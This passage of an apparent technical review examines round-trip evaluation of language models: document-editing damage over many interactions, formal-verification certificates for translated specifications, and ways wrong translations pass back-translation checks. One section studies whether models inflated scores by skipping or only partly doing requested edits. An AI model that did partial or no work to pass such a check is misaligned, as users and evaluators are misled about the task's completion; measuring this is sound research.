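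The method also requires edits that can be undone. Two entries with the same date could return in either order, so when an edit would lose such information, the instructions require the model to record it, for example in an extra file. Summaries and free rewriting are excluded because many originals could lead to the same result. In a small additional experiment with pictures, one edit gives a tree autumn colours, and the reverse edit is to make it a "more spring-like green". The autumn picture does not show which green the leaves had before, so even a perfect editor could lose points. The best image models scored about 30% after 20 interactions, but some of the apparent damage may not come from editing mistakes.

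### Deciding whether two documents match

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each field. Each program first breaks the document into labelled parts and then compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients does not. To test each program, they removed parts of a document and required the score to fall at least in proportion to the amount removed.

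They then used 9,851 returned documents to check whether a general-purpose measure could have replaced the specialised scores. Scores from GPT 5.4, acting as a judge, had a correlation of 0.63 with the specialised scores. On the roughly 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original's, the correlation fell to 0.47. Several simpler measures reached about 0.40 on these harder cases, and BERTScore reached 0.28, probably because it could process only the beginning of most documents. The judges and embedding measures tended to give high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

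This comparison treats the specialised programs' results as correct, so it cannot show whether the program or the judge was right in a particular disagreement. Still, a program that checks every amount in a ledger has an obvious advantage over a judge reading several thousand tokens. The language-model judges in M-GATE agreed much better with human linguists, but they compared short texts, so those results may not carry over to long documents full of figures.

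When a round trip scored badly, Laban and colleagues looked for faults in the comparison program or the instructions and corrected them. This reduced false alarms but could not catch false passes, because those score well.

### How much the models damaged

The table gives the average score for some of the 19 models. A score of 100 means that the returned document matches the original.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
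|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25% on average by the end, which Laban and colleagues describe as corrupting a quarter of the document's content. Across all 19 models, the loss was about half. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a single round trip predicted performance on longer work poorly.

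Most of the damage came from occasional large failures rather than steady wear. Laban and colleagues call a failure critical if one round trip lowers the score by at least 10 points. They attribute about 80% of the total loss to such failures, and the share for individual models ranges from 81% to 97%. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had included at least one. A user of Gemini 3.1 Pro would therefore often have received a nearly intact document and sometimes a badly damaged one, neither of which the average of 80.9 describes well.

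The kind of damage also differed between models. Missing content accounted for about 70% of the loss in the weakest models and about a quarter in the Claude models, where the rest came from content that was present but wrong. Wrong content is harder for a user to notice because the document still has roughly the expected length.

GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its final score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools for reading files and running code lowered the score to 68.3, although Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up and say that a better one might do more.

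The variety of edits also mattered. In a smaller test, GPT 5.4 finished at 66.9 when the edits varied and at 87.1 when it repeated a single edit and its reversal ten times. Laban and colleagues suggest that the model settles into a stable cycle when it repeats an edit. This cycle preserves whatever the first round trip produced, including its mistakes, so a long series of identical round trips adds less evidence than one might expect from its length.

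All these scores are for models available by March 2026, and progress had been fast until then. In the tests by Laban and colleagues, the final score rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4. The 25% loss should therefore not be read as a lasting limit.

### Whether the models did the edits

A model that returned every document unchanged would get a perfect score. To check whether anything like this had happened, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify how far the model had attempted the instruction in each of 12,409 individual steps, regardless of whether the result was correct. It classified 93.8% of steps as full or partial attempts. The figure was still 82.3% among round trips that scored below 20, so most very low scores came from failed attempts rather than ignored instructions.

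But 16.7% of all steps were only partial attempts. A partial edit changes less and is easier to undo, so it can raise the score. In round trips that scored 98 or more, the judge classified 9.5% of steps as partial. This is close to a direct observation of false passes, since an edit that leaves out part of the instruction is wrong even if the document comes back intact. The 9.5% figure is only a rough guide because it covers reversals as well as edits, omits complete attempts that were wrong, and relies on a judge that was also one of the models tested.

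Laban and colleagues state that a high score does not guarantee a good forward edit, and that the score should be read as measuring "content preservation through editing cycles". Microsoft Research's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), likewise describes the work as a controlled evaluation of how well models preserve information.

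The paper's main conclusion, that models damage documents during long tasks, is based on low scores, so it avoids much of this problem. If a ledger comes back with entries missing, the model made a mistake somewhere, provided that the edit was reversible and the comparison was sound. In translation, it matters which step was at fault, because the return step is only there to test the forward one. Here, a user might request either job, splitting a ledger or merging files, so an error in either is evidence against relying on the model. Undetected errors would mean that the real damage was greater than reported.

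The favourable results need more caution. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Seventeen of the 19 models met this standard for Python code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields. Those scores show that the original content survived ten round trips. Someone would have to examine the edited versions before the model changed them back to find out whether they were correct.

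## The case for certificates: round trips whose ends can be proved equivalent

A computer can sometimes prove that two texts in formal logic agree in every possible case, which unit tests and language-model judges cannot establish. The strongest claim for round trips, that a pass can serve as a certificate, depends on this kind of proof.

### A proof is only as good as its statement

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Someone first has to formalise the requirement, which means translating it from English into a specification. Language models increasingly do this translation, and the proof cannot show whether the specification matches the requirement.

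*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a requirement to sort a list. Suppose the specification demands only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and a computer will accept the proof that it does. The specification left out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

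Mathematics has the same problem. In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) describe an exam question that asks for a proof that a sequence is arithmetic, meaning that its terms change by equal steps. A model's formal version listed this conclusion among the assumptions, so the statement was easy to prove, but the proof did not show that the sequence was arithmetic.

*ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) measured how far a formal statement can be trusted just because a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, accepts it. Five models translated competition problems between proof assistants. One of these, Lean, accepted 322 translated statements as well formed, but Wu and colleagues could prove only 174 of them (54%) equivalent to a trusted Lean version. Some of the other 148 may also be equivalent, because the search for proofs was limited. In 16 cases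 the trusted statement implied the translation but the search found no proof of the reverse, which suggests that the translation was too weak.

They also ran round trips on 100 theorems. The models formalised an English statement, described the result in English and formalised the description.

| Proof assistant | First formal statement accepted | Second formal statement accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 10.8% | 11.4% |
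| Isabelle | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| Rocq | 32.7% | 31.7% |
| HOL Light | 31.3% | 32.4% |

These rates measure only whether the statements were well formed. A model could score perfectly while changing the meaning of every theorem.

### What a solver can decide

To test two formulas *A* and *B* for equivalence, researchers often use a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. They ask it for a case in which *A* and *B* differ:

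¬( *A* ↔ *B* )

If the solver proves that the two formulas never differ, they are equivalent. Otherwise it may return a counterexample. For "age ≥ 18" and "age > 18", it would return an age of 18. A judge reading two long paragraphs could easily miss that difference.

A solver may also stop without an answer, because no method can settle every question in richer logics. Failure to prove two formulas equivalent therefore doesn't show that they differ, and a correct output can fail the round-trip test because the solver found no proof.

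Theorems need extra care because any two true theorems are logically equivalent. A program could prove that 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Pythagoras's theorem by proving each separately. A useful test has to limit the permitted steps so that the proof derives one statement from the other. Wu and colleagues restrict the steps in their test.

*ProofBridge* (2025) describes proving two Lean theorems equivalent as tractable, but measuring how well an English theorem matches a Lean one as "an unsolved challenge". A proof of equivalence needs two formal texts, and an English requirement is not formal. The methods below differ in where they get the second formal text.

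### Clover: three descriptions of one program

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) compares a program's code, an English description of what it does, and its annotations, which are formal statements of what must be true before the program runs and after it finishes. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the annotations require that the list is not empty and that the result is in the list and at least as large as every item.

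Clover accepts a program only if it passes six checks. In one, the verifier built into the programming language Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies the annotations. In each of the other five, GPT-4 writes one of the three descriptions from another, and Clover compares the new version with the existing one.

Sun and colleagues tested 60 textbook programs and four deliberately damaged versions of each. The table covers the correct programs and one kind of damage, in which the code and annotations agree with each other but not with the English, as would happen if a requirement were misread. Each check had ten tries and passed if any succeeded.

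| Check | Method of comparison | Correct programs passed | Damaged programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code against annotations | Proof | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Annotations to code | Five test inputs | 57 | 27 |
| English to annotations | Proof of equivalence | 53 | 60 |
| Annotations to English | GPT-4 as judge | 60 | 27 |
| Code to English | GPT-4 as judge | 60 | 40 |
| English to code | Five test inputs | 56 | 55 |
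| All six | | 52 | 60 |

The check that ended in a proof of equivalence rejected every damaged program. GPT-4 was a much more lenient judge and, according to Sun and colleagues, often overlooked omissions and additions. The proof-based check also rejected seven correct programs, mostly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny.

Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) with one try per check and 52 (87%) with ten. It accepted none of the 240 damaged versions in either case. This is encouraging, but each kind of damage was tested on 60 programs, so the false-pass rate for any one kind could still be almost 5% at 95% confidence.

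Another experiment used GPT-4's own mistakes. GPT-4 wrote code and annotations from each program's English description 20 times, and got at least one answer right for 41 of the 60 programs. Clover accepted a right answer for 39 of those 41 and never accepted a wrong one.

These results depend on precise descriptions. Clover assumes that the English, the code and the annotations each determine a single result for every input, but few requirements outside textbooks are that exact.

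Sun and colleagues also analyse a single check mathematically. Under their assumptions, it accepts a consistent pair of descriptions with probability at least *l* · *p* · *c*₁, and an inconsistent pair with probability at most

*u* · *p* · (1 − *c*₀) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*₀) + *c*₀

Here *c*₁ is the probability that the model's most likely translation matches the existing text when the pair is consistent, and *c*₀ is the same probability when the pair is inconsistent. The model produces its most likely meaning with probability at least *l* and any other meaning with probability at most *u*, and *p* is the probability that these limits hold. If *c*₀ is 5%, *u* is 0.1% and *p* is 99%, the bound on false passes is 6.0%, and *c*₀ contributes five of those six percentage points. Sun and colleagues assume that *c*₀ is close to zero, so their theorem does not show that the model rarely shares a misreading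 with the text it is checking.

### Formalising a rule twice

Clover's most effective check goes back to the original English, so a misreading has to happen twice to get through. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, obtain their second formal text differently. They work on Texas statutes, using 150 traffic rules and 77 rules on hunting and fishing. Their method has six steps:

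1. A language model translates the English rule into a formula, using a fixed vocabulary for concepts such as vehicles, roads and speeds.
2. In a separate request, the model translates the formula back into English without seeing the rule.
3. In another request, it translates that English into a second formula.
4. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.
5. If they are not, a model reads the rule, both formulas and the returned English, and names the earliest step that changed the meaning.
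6. The model redoes that step with the explanation in hand, and then all the later ones. The process stops when the formulas agree or after three rounds of repair.

The solver thus compares the forward output with a second formula derived from it. The original rule is not part of the comparison.

The table gives the share of rules for which the two formulas agreed. "Start again" means redoing the whole process after a failure, up to three times.

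| Rules and model | No repair | Start again | Diagnose and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 did worse with diagnosis because it nearly always identified the first step as the faulty one, which meant redoing every step. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did the rest, agreement rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

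More agreement does not necessarily mean better formulas. The user wants the first formula, and repairing the second or third step does not change it. Claude attributed about three-quarters of the traffic failures to those steps. Such repairs can remove false alarms, but they cannot correct a misreading of the law.

### A misread "unless"

An invented rule shows how a mistake passes a round-trip test. Let *W* mean "an officer waves the driver through" and *S* mean "the driver must stop". The arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

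| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Rule | A driver must stop at the crossing unless an officer waves the driver through. |
| Correct formula | ¬*W* → *S* |
| First formula, misread | *W* → *S* |
| Returned English | If an officer waves the driver through, the driver must stop. |
| Second formula | *W* → *S* |

The first formula has the exception backwards. Under it, drivers must stop when an officer waves them on, but need not stop when there is no officer. The model then accurately describes this formula and accurately formalises the description. This produces an identical formula, so the solver finds no case in which the two differ.

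The solver would have found the mistake immediately if it had been able to compare *W* → *S* with the correct formula. When no officer is present and there is no duty to stop, *W* → *S* is true and the correct formula is false. But nobody had the correct formula, and the model used the original sentence only once, when it misread the rule. The solver has certified only that two formal texts agree, not that either expresses what the rule meant.

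If the second and third steps never made a mistake, the two formulas would always agree, however bad the first one was. An error in the first step shows only when it makes a later step go wrong, for instance when the formula is so odd that the model misdescribes or quietly corrects it. Better models will therefore raise fewer false alarms, but may also let more wrong formulas pass.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

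Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement "necessary but not sufficient", and they accept the reason just given for its insufficiency. In their example, the first formula omits one of a rule's conditions, and the returned English and the second formula omit it too.

A faithful formula can still fail the test. One of the researchers, without seeing the solver's results, judged 25 of Claude's first formulas against the original rules. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor faults, so most failures in this sample were false alarms. Exceptions such as "unless" could be one cause, since Amrollahi and colleagues found cases in which the model reworded an exception in the second step and then inverted it in the third.

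Of the formulas that passed, 7% had faults, compared with 27% of those that did not pass. But if passing were unrelated to faithfulness, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The sample also contained no seriously wrong formulas, so it cannot show how often one would pass.

An added entailment check compares the original rule with the returned English, using a smaller language model to estimate whether each follows from the other. If the returned English does not follow from the rule, the formula may have added something. If the rule does not follow from the returned English, something may be missing. This ordinary round trip from English to English could catch the misread "unless" because it includes the original sentence.

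Amrollahi and colleagues used this check only to analyse their results, not to decide which formulas to accept. Across both models and both sets of rules, the check after repair marked the returned English as unrelated to the rule or contradicting it for 15% of the rules that had passed and 31% of those that had failed. Agreement between the formulas was therefore informative, but many more rules passed than failed, so 57 of the 80 marked rules had passed. Not all 57 were false passes, because the entailment model makes mistakes on legal text and the fault may lie in the returned English. But 57 is too many to treat agreement as a certificate.

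### Compared with a model that reads both texts

A simpler approach is to ask a model whether the English requirement and the formal statement match. Yu and colleagues compared this direct judge with a round trip, using Lean statements that models had written for Chinese university entrance exam questions and that people had labelled as right or wrong. DeepSeek-V3 did all the translating and judging, and the round trip ended with a comparison of English texts, not a proof.

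| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Precision usually means the share of accepted statements that are right, recall means the share of right statements that are accepted, and F1 combines the two. One sentence in *Mathesis* seems to use "recall" to mean the share of errors found, but the rest of the paper fits the usual definition. Under that definition, the round trip had a lower F1 than the direct judge because it rejected half the right statements. But only 7% of the statements it accepted were wrong, compared with 27% for the direct judge, so it would have made the better certificate.

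Yu and colleagues' LeanScorer did even better without a round trip. It splits the problem into conditions and conclusions, and a model checks each against the Lean statement. LeanScorer rejects the statement if there is even one major mismatch.

In October 2026 Amster and colleagues published a much larger comparison, with 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. About a third of the statements had been reworded without changing their meaning, so a judge could not do well just by spotting edits. In their method, claimcheck, one model describes the formal statement in English without seeing the requirement, and a second compares the description with the requirement. The requirement is hidden from the first model because someone who has just read "sort a list" expects the formal statement to describe sorting. When Amster and colleagues let the first model see the requirement, the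 share of wrong statements that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

The table gives the average of two percentages: the share of correct statements accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected. The guidance listed harmless rewordings and common kinds of mismatch, and claimcheck's judge received the same list.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
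| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with guidance | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of wrong statements and the guided direct judge caught 95.9%, so claimcheck's false-pass rate was nearly three times as high. If one statement in ten were wrong, about 1.5% of the statements claimcheck accepted would be wrong, compared with 0.6% for the direct judge. The direct judge would therefore be the better certificate for Lean, although it would reject 30% of the right statements and claimcheck only 13%. On Dafny, claimcheck was better both at catching wrong statements and at accepting right ones.

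*Mathesis* found the opposite pattern, in which the round trip was stricter than the direct judge. The instructions probably explain part of this, because Amster and colleagues told their judge which differences to ignore and removed an earlier instruction to be strict.

The advantage also shrank as judges improved. Amster and colleagues tested other judges on a version of claimcheck that showed the judge the formal statement as well as its description. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18.6 to 25.2 points higher with this version than as a direct judge without guidance. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored 91.4 to 94.8 as a direct judge, and with guidance it did about as well as with the round trip. A blind description seems to help mainly when the judge has trouble reading formal languages.

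### Filtering and ranking candidates

A round trip can still be useful when nobody treats a pass as final. Lean Workbook (2024) is a large collection of mathematics problems with Lean versions. According to Amster and colleagues, its creators had each Lean statement translated back into English and asked a model whether the two English texts posed the same problem. Losing good statements to a filter like this is acceptable if there are plenty more. *Mathesis* modelled its round trip on this filter, and if its results carried over to Lean Workbook, the filter would discard half the good statements and 7% of the statements it kept would be wrong.

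*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of a textbook translated into Lean, uses both a direct judge and a blind round trip. The direct judge checks separately whether the Lean statement implies the English one and whether the English implies the Lean. If only the first is true, the Lean theorem is stronger than the textbook's, which is a much less serious fault than failing to capture it.

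*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) uses round trips to choose between several translations of an English statement into a formal assertion. An assertion is a statement about a program that a computer can test by running the program. The paper's tool, Monty, has a model write five candidate assertions and describe each in English. A judge then scores whether every clause of the original English appears in the description, and vice versa. Monty averages eight of these scores and drops candidates whose average is below a threshold.

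On 416 assertions about Java programs, 75.0% of the first answers from Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model, were correct, compared with 91.6% of the answers Monty returned with the same model. Monty also runs the program on test inputs, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the round trip. Liu and colleagues measured the comparison separately, by the probability that a right candidate scores higher than a wrong one. This probability was 0.66 for clause-by-clause comparison, 0.62 for a direct judge and 0.61 for a simple round trip, where guessing would give 0.5. They say the comparison is not a "correctness oracle".

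In one of their examples, the requirement for adding an item to a list is that, if the chosen position is valid, the item will be there afterwards. One candidate formal version left out the position at the end of the list, and its English description revealed the omission. Another received a perfect score because its description said that the item in the chosen position "equals the inserted element", as the requirement intended. But the formal version used a comparison that fails when the inserted item is null, Java's marker for "no object". The description had lost that detail, and Monty found the fault only by running the code.

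## How wrong outputs come back looking right

Critics and defenders of round trips disagree most directly about how often wrong outputs pass. Researchers have documented several ways this can happen but measured only some of them, and the clearest measurement comes from a small model.

### Text in the wrong language

If a model writes Danish when asked for Greenlandic, the output is useless to its intended reader but easy to translate back into English. The back-translation may even match the original more closely than it would have with real Greenlandic, because models know Danish far better.

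*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* reports this problem in Google's smaller models, which often produced Danish instead of Greenlandic and Hindi instead of Sanskrit. The researchers traced much of the problem to the training data, which a larger model had made by translating English sentences. Their filters for these faults removed 18% of the Greenlandic data and 16% of the Sanskrit. When the English came from messier web pages, the figures rose to 30% and 37%. Plain copying was much rarer, at about 1% of outputs when the larger model translated single English words.

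The language-identification filter in their round-trip score excludes middle texts in the wrong language, and a language gets no score if fewer than 10% of its middle texts pass. This "loose" version averages only the texts that pass, so failures do not lower the score. If 12 of 100 sentences came out in the right language and returned with an average chrF of 60, the language would score 60. A "strict" version multiplies the score by the share of sentences in the right language, which would reduce it to 7.2.

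The strict version agreed less well with reference-based scores than the loose one, even though it sounds safer. For translation out of English across 30 languages, the correlation was 0.46 for the loose version and 0.12 for the strict one. The researchers attribute this to errors in language identification. For example, the program often labelled Bosnian as Croatian, and the two are often indistinguishable in writing.

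The loose version is also unreliable for closely related languages. English written in Cyrillic letters got an excellent round-trip score, though turning it back into ordinary English hardly requires translation. Nigerian Pidgin, which is close to English, had a high chrF of about 60 even against human references, yet people rated a fifth of the translations as nonsense or the wrong language. The researchers think a low round-trip score for such languages probably does mean poor translation, but "a high value may well mean something other than high quality".

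More recent models seem less likely to copy whole texts. A model that left every text in English would get a perfect score on LiT, so the near-zero scores in LiT's low-resource chains mean that those models at least attempted a translation.

### Idioms translated word for word

Somers's "tit for tat" came back intact from a meaningless Portuguese phrase, and the same could happen with a fluent modern system. Suppose a model translates "It's raining cats and dogs" into French as *Il pleut des chats et des chiens*, which is grammatical but not a French idiom. Translating it back literally restores the English exactly. A less literal return translation would probably restore it too, because the model could match the odd French to the English idiom.

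The correct French, *Il pleut des cordes*, literally means "It's raining ropes". A good return model would translate it as "It's pouring", which a tolerant judge would accept. A literal return model would produce a sentence about ropes, so the right translation can fail while the wrong one passes.

Skorobogat and colleagues included idioms in a separate test of whether the old objections to round trips still apply. They wrote 60 English sentences, 12 for each of five kinds of difficulty, and sent each one through LiT's eight four-language chains, for 480 items. The table gives the percentage of items that passed, showing both the average over 22 model configurations and the result for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash.

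| Kind of difficulty | Average | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract uses of physical words, such as "a heavy decision" | 54.8 | 83.3 |
| Sentences whose structure is unclear until late | 39.9 | 77.1 |
| Words with several meanings | 39.2 | 68.8 |
| Shifts between formal, casual and technical language | 37.5 | 60.4 |
| Idioms and cultural metaphors | 35.3 | 65.6 |

Most idioms failed, so literal translation evidently doesn't guarantee a pass, at least over four languages. But the idioms that passed could include both good and literal translations, which the scores cannot distinguish. The instructions were to use natural, idiomatic language and avoid translating word for word, which should have reduced literal translation.

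### Formality, gender and grammar that English does not show

A wrong gender or level of formality can disappear when the text is translated back into English, just as the German *depressiv* did. If a woman writes "I'm tired" and the Spanish translation is *Estoy cansado*, the Spanish describes a man but still comes back as "I'm tired". An email to a judge that uses the informal German *du* comes back with an ordinary "you".

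Adding more languages does not solve this problem if the chain ends in English. A wrong level of politeness could persist from Japanese through Korean and Russian and disappear only in the final translation into English. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that inappropriate formality in an intermediate translation can vanish this way.

Grammatical errors can disappear too. Burkert and colleagues give examples from M-GATE's grammar task:

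| Language | What is wrong | English meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | *Thaimaaseen* has the wrong ending and should be *Thaimaahan* | We were supposed to go to Thailand. |
| Czech | The verb for "avoid" has an object in the wrong case | We must avoid these unnecessary mistakes in the future. |
| Khmer | The counting word is not the one used for clothes | I bought two sets of clothes. |
| Fijian | The verb for "eat" is the form that takes no object | We ate the fish that was caught in the morning. |

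The English is normal in each case. The sentences with errors still convey their meaning, so a check for meaning alone should pass them, but someone about to publish the text would want to know about the errors.

Models cannot yet reliably catch such errors by reading the Finnish or Czech. On M-GATE's deliberately hard sentences, the best result was a Matthews correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Models more often accepted bad sentences than rejected good ones. Nearly all such errors should pass a round trip, because an accurate English translation would not show them.

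### Return models that restore the intended meaning

A return model can also repair a garbled or unlikely statement in the forward output by writing what the author probably meant. Moon and colleagues suspected this had happened when "Kim" came back as "Kim Jong Un".

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) measured the effect by planting errors in translated manuals for farm machinery. The test set has 5,332 errors in 24 languages, each a single change to one passage. Some change a number or unit, such as 30 hours to 300. Others replace a word with its opposite, weaken "must" to "should", or remove a "not" or a condition such as "after cleaning". EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model, then translated each altered passage into English. An error counted as detected if the English showed the altered meaning.

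Oksanen ran the test twice, first with the model as released and then after further training on ten manuals from the same manufacturer. A company might reasonably train a model this way to improve its translations. For comparison, Oksanen also trained the model to read the English and the translation together and report any difference.

| Planted error | Round trip, original model | Round trip, after training | Direct comparison, after training |
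|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| Removed negation | 85% | 66% | 98% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% | 62% |
| All six types | 81% | 65% | 91% |

Some of the undetected errors came back garbled, with neither the original meaning nor the altered one, and a careful reader might have noticed them. Oksanen reports that counting these as detected would put detection at 95% before training and 77% after it, excluding removed conditions. In the remaining 5% and 23% of cases, the return model restored the correct English and completely hid the error. These are actual false-pass rates because every passage contained a known error.

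The usual measures of translation quality improved over the same training. The average chrF of the English translations rose from 50.9 to 70.7, and COMET, a neural measure, from 80.0 to 84.9. Most of the improvement came from passages that resembled the training manuals. Because manufacturers reuse text, 69% of the passages in one test manual and 42% in the other appeared word for word in the training set. After training, 21% of the translations of unaltered passages matched the published English exactly, up from 1%. The model had partly memorised the manuals, so it could write "must" because the manual always uses "must", even when the translation it was given used "should".

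On unfamiliar text, the trained model arguably translated worse. A separate model judged that 67.8% of its translations kept the meaning of the English, compared with 80.5% of the original model's. Training therefore hid more errors by making the model familiar with the documents, not by making it better at translation. Larger models were trained on far more manuals, contracts and scriptures, so they might restore standard wording in the same way, but an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model cannot show how often.

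Telling the model not to make repairs was not enough. Oksanen instructed it, both before and after training, to translate exactly what the text says and not to "correct, complete or improve the content". *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) uses a similar precaution with a much stronger model. GPT-5.5 translated 3,000 English versions of Pali passages back into Pali, with instructions to avoid reconstructing source text it had not seen. The precaution makes sense for well-known scriptures, which a large model may have partly memorized.

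### Whether current models leave awkward phrasing alone

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that repair is much less of a problem in current models. They found that when an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, stronger models often reproduced the awkwardness because they followed the instruction to translate faithfully. They conclude that round trips with such models "largely overcome the classical criticisms".

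The evidence for this is manual inspection, with no count of how many translations were inspected or how many the models repaired. The instructions told the model to preserve meaning, tone and register, but they also told it to write naturally, which encourages it to smooth out awkward text.

Their other evidence is that the models ranked much as they had in the main benchmark. The rank correlations between the 480-item test and the main benchmark's categories ran from 0.78 for informal text to 0.96 for basic meaning. But nobody scored the intermediate translations in either test, and a stable ranking doesn't show how many false passes there were. If false passes added ten points to every model's score, the rankings would not change. If strong models repaired more errors than weak ones, they would gain in both tests and the rankings would still agree.

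A return model that translates faithfully, awkward phrasing included, exposes a wrong number or a missing "not", but it can hide an idiom that was translated too literally. If "It's raining cats and dogs" becomes *Il pleut des chats et des chiens*, a word-for-word translation back restores the original English, and the comparison doesn't reveal the mistake in the French.

Skorobogat and colleagues could test their claim with the method Oksanen used. They would plant errors in good intermediate translations, have a strong model translate the altered translations into English, and count how many errors remained in the English.

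### Conventions that only the model shares

The system that swapped red and blue passed because it made the same substitution in both directions. Google's researchers found similar mistakes in languages that their model had learned without any translated text. The model confused words that occur in similar contexts, especially the names of animals, colours and times of day. Translating from Tsonga, a language of southern Africa, it turned "red, orange, and yellow" into "red, purple and pink". Translating from Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, it wrote that a lion would be stronger than "a miniature crocodile", where the reference translation had "tiger".

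The model made a similar mistake in the other direction. In about a quarter of the languages, it translated "English Language" as the name of the target language, so the Tsonga phrase meant "the Tsonga language". If the return step made the same association, the phrase would come back as "English Language". The researchers did not check how often the two directions made matching mistakes, so these examples show that the model makes errors that could produce false passes, but not how often they do.

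The extinct language Etruscan illustrates the problem. Some 13,000 inscriptions survive, but almost no translated text. Scholars have identified two words as the numbers four and six but cannot agree which is which. A translator who swapped their meanings in both directions would still recover the original words, so a round trip would not reveal the mistake.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) examined a convention that is easier to measure, the words a model uses for probabilities. They gave a model a probability between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate request, they asked the same model what number the phrase represented. The round-trip error is the difference between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials for each model.

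Some error is unavoidable because a few phrases cannot distinguish a hundred numbers. If a model returns only *k* different numbers, the average error is at least 25/*k* when those numbers are evenly spaced. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Minimum average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
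| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The better models were therefore quite consistent with themselves. The researchers also asked 19 models what probability each of 11 common phrases expressed, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of human readers. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other phrases, the models tended to give higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

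Suppose a model describes a 51% risk of a side effect as "possible" and then translates the word back to 51%. The round trip is perfect, but the average reader would think the risk was much lower. Readers also disagree with each other, since some read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%.

The models' average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96, close to the 100 expected of exact opposites, whereas the human averages added up to 85. Asking models to explain their answers usually made each model more consistent but increased the differences between models.

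Self-consistency was still somewhat related to human usage. Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, two of the models with the worst round trips, also differed most from people on "unlikely" and "improbable". Bad round trips were a useful warning about these two models, but stronger models were still biased despite their good round trips.

### Consistent models and medical mistakes

A model can also check its own work by judging it instead of translating it back. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied whether a model that agrees with itself in this way is more reliable. In one of their 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In others, it gives an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid. They ran such tests on ten models and 491 concepts.

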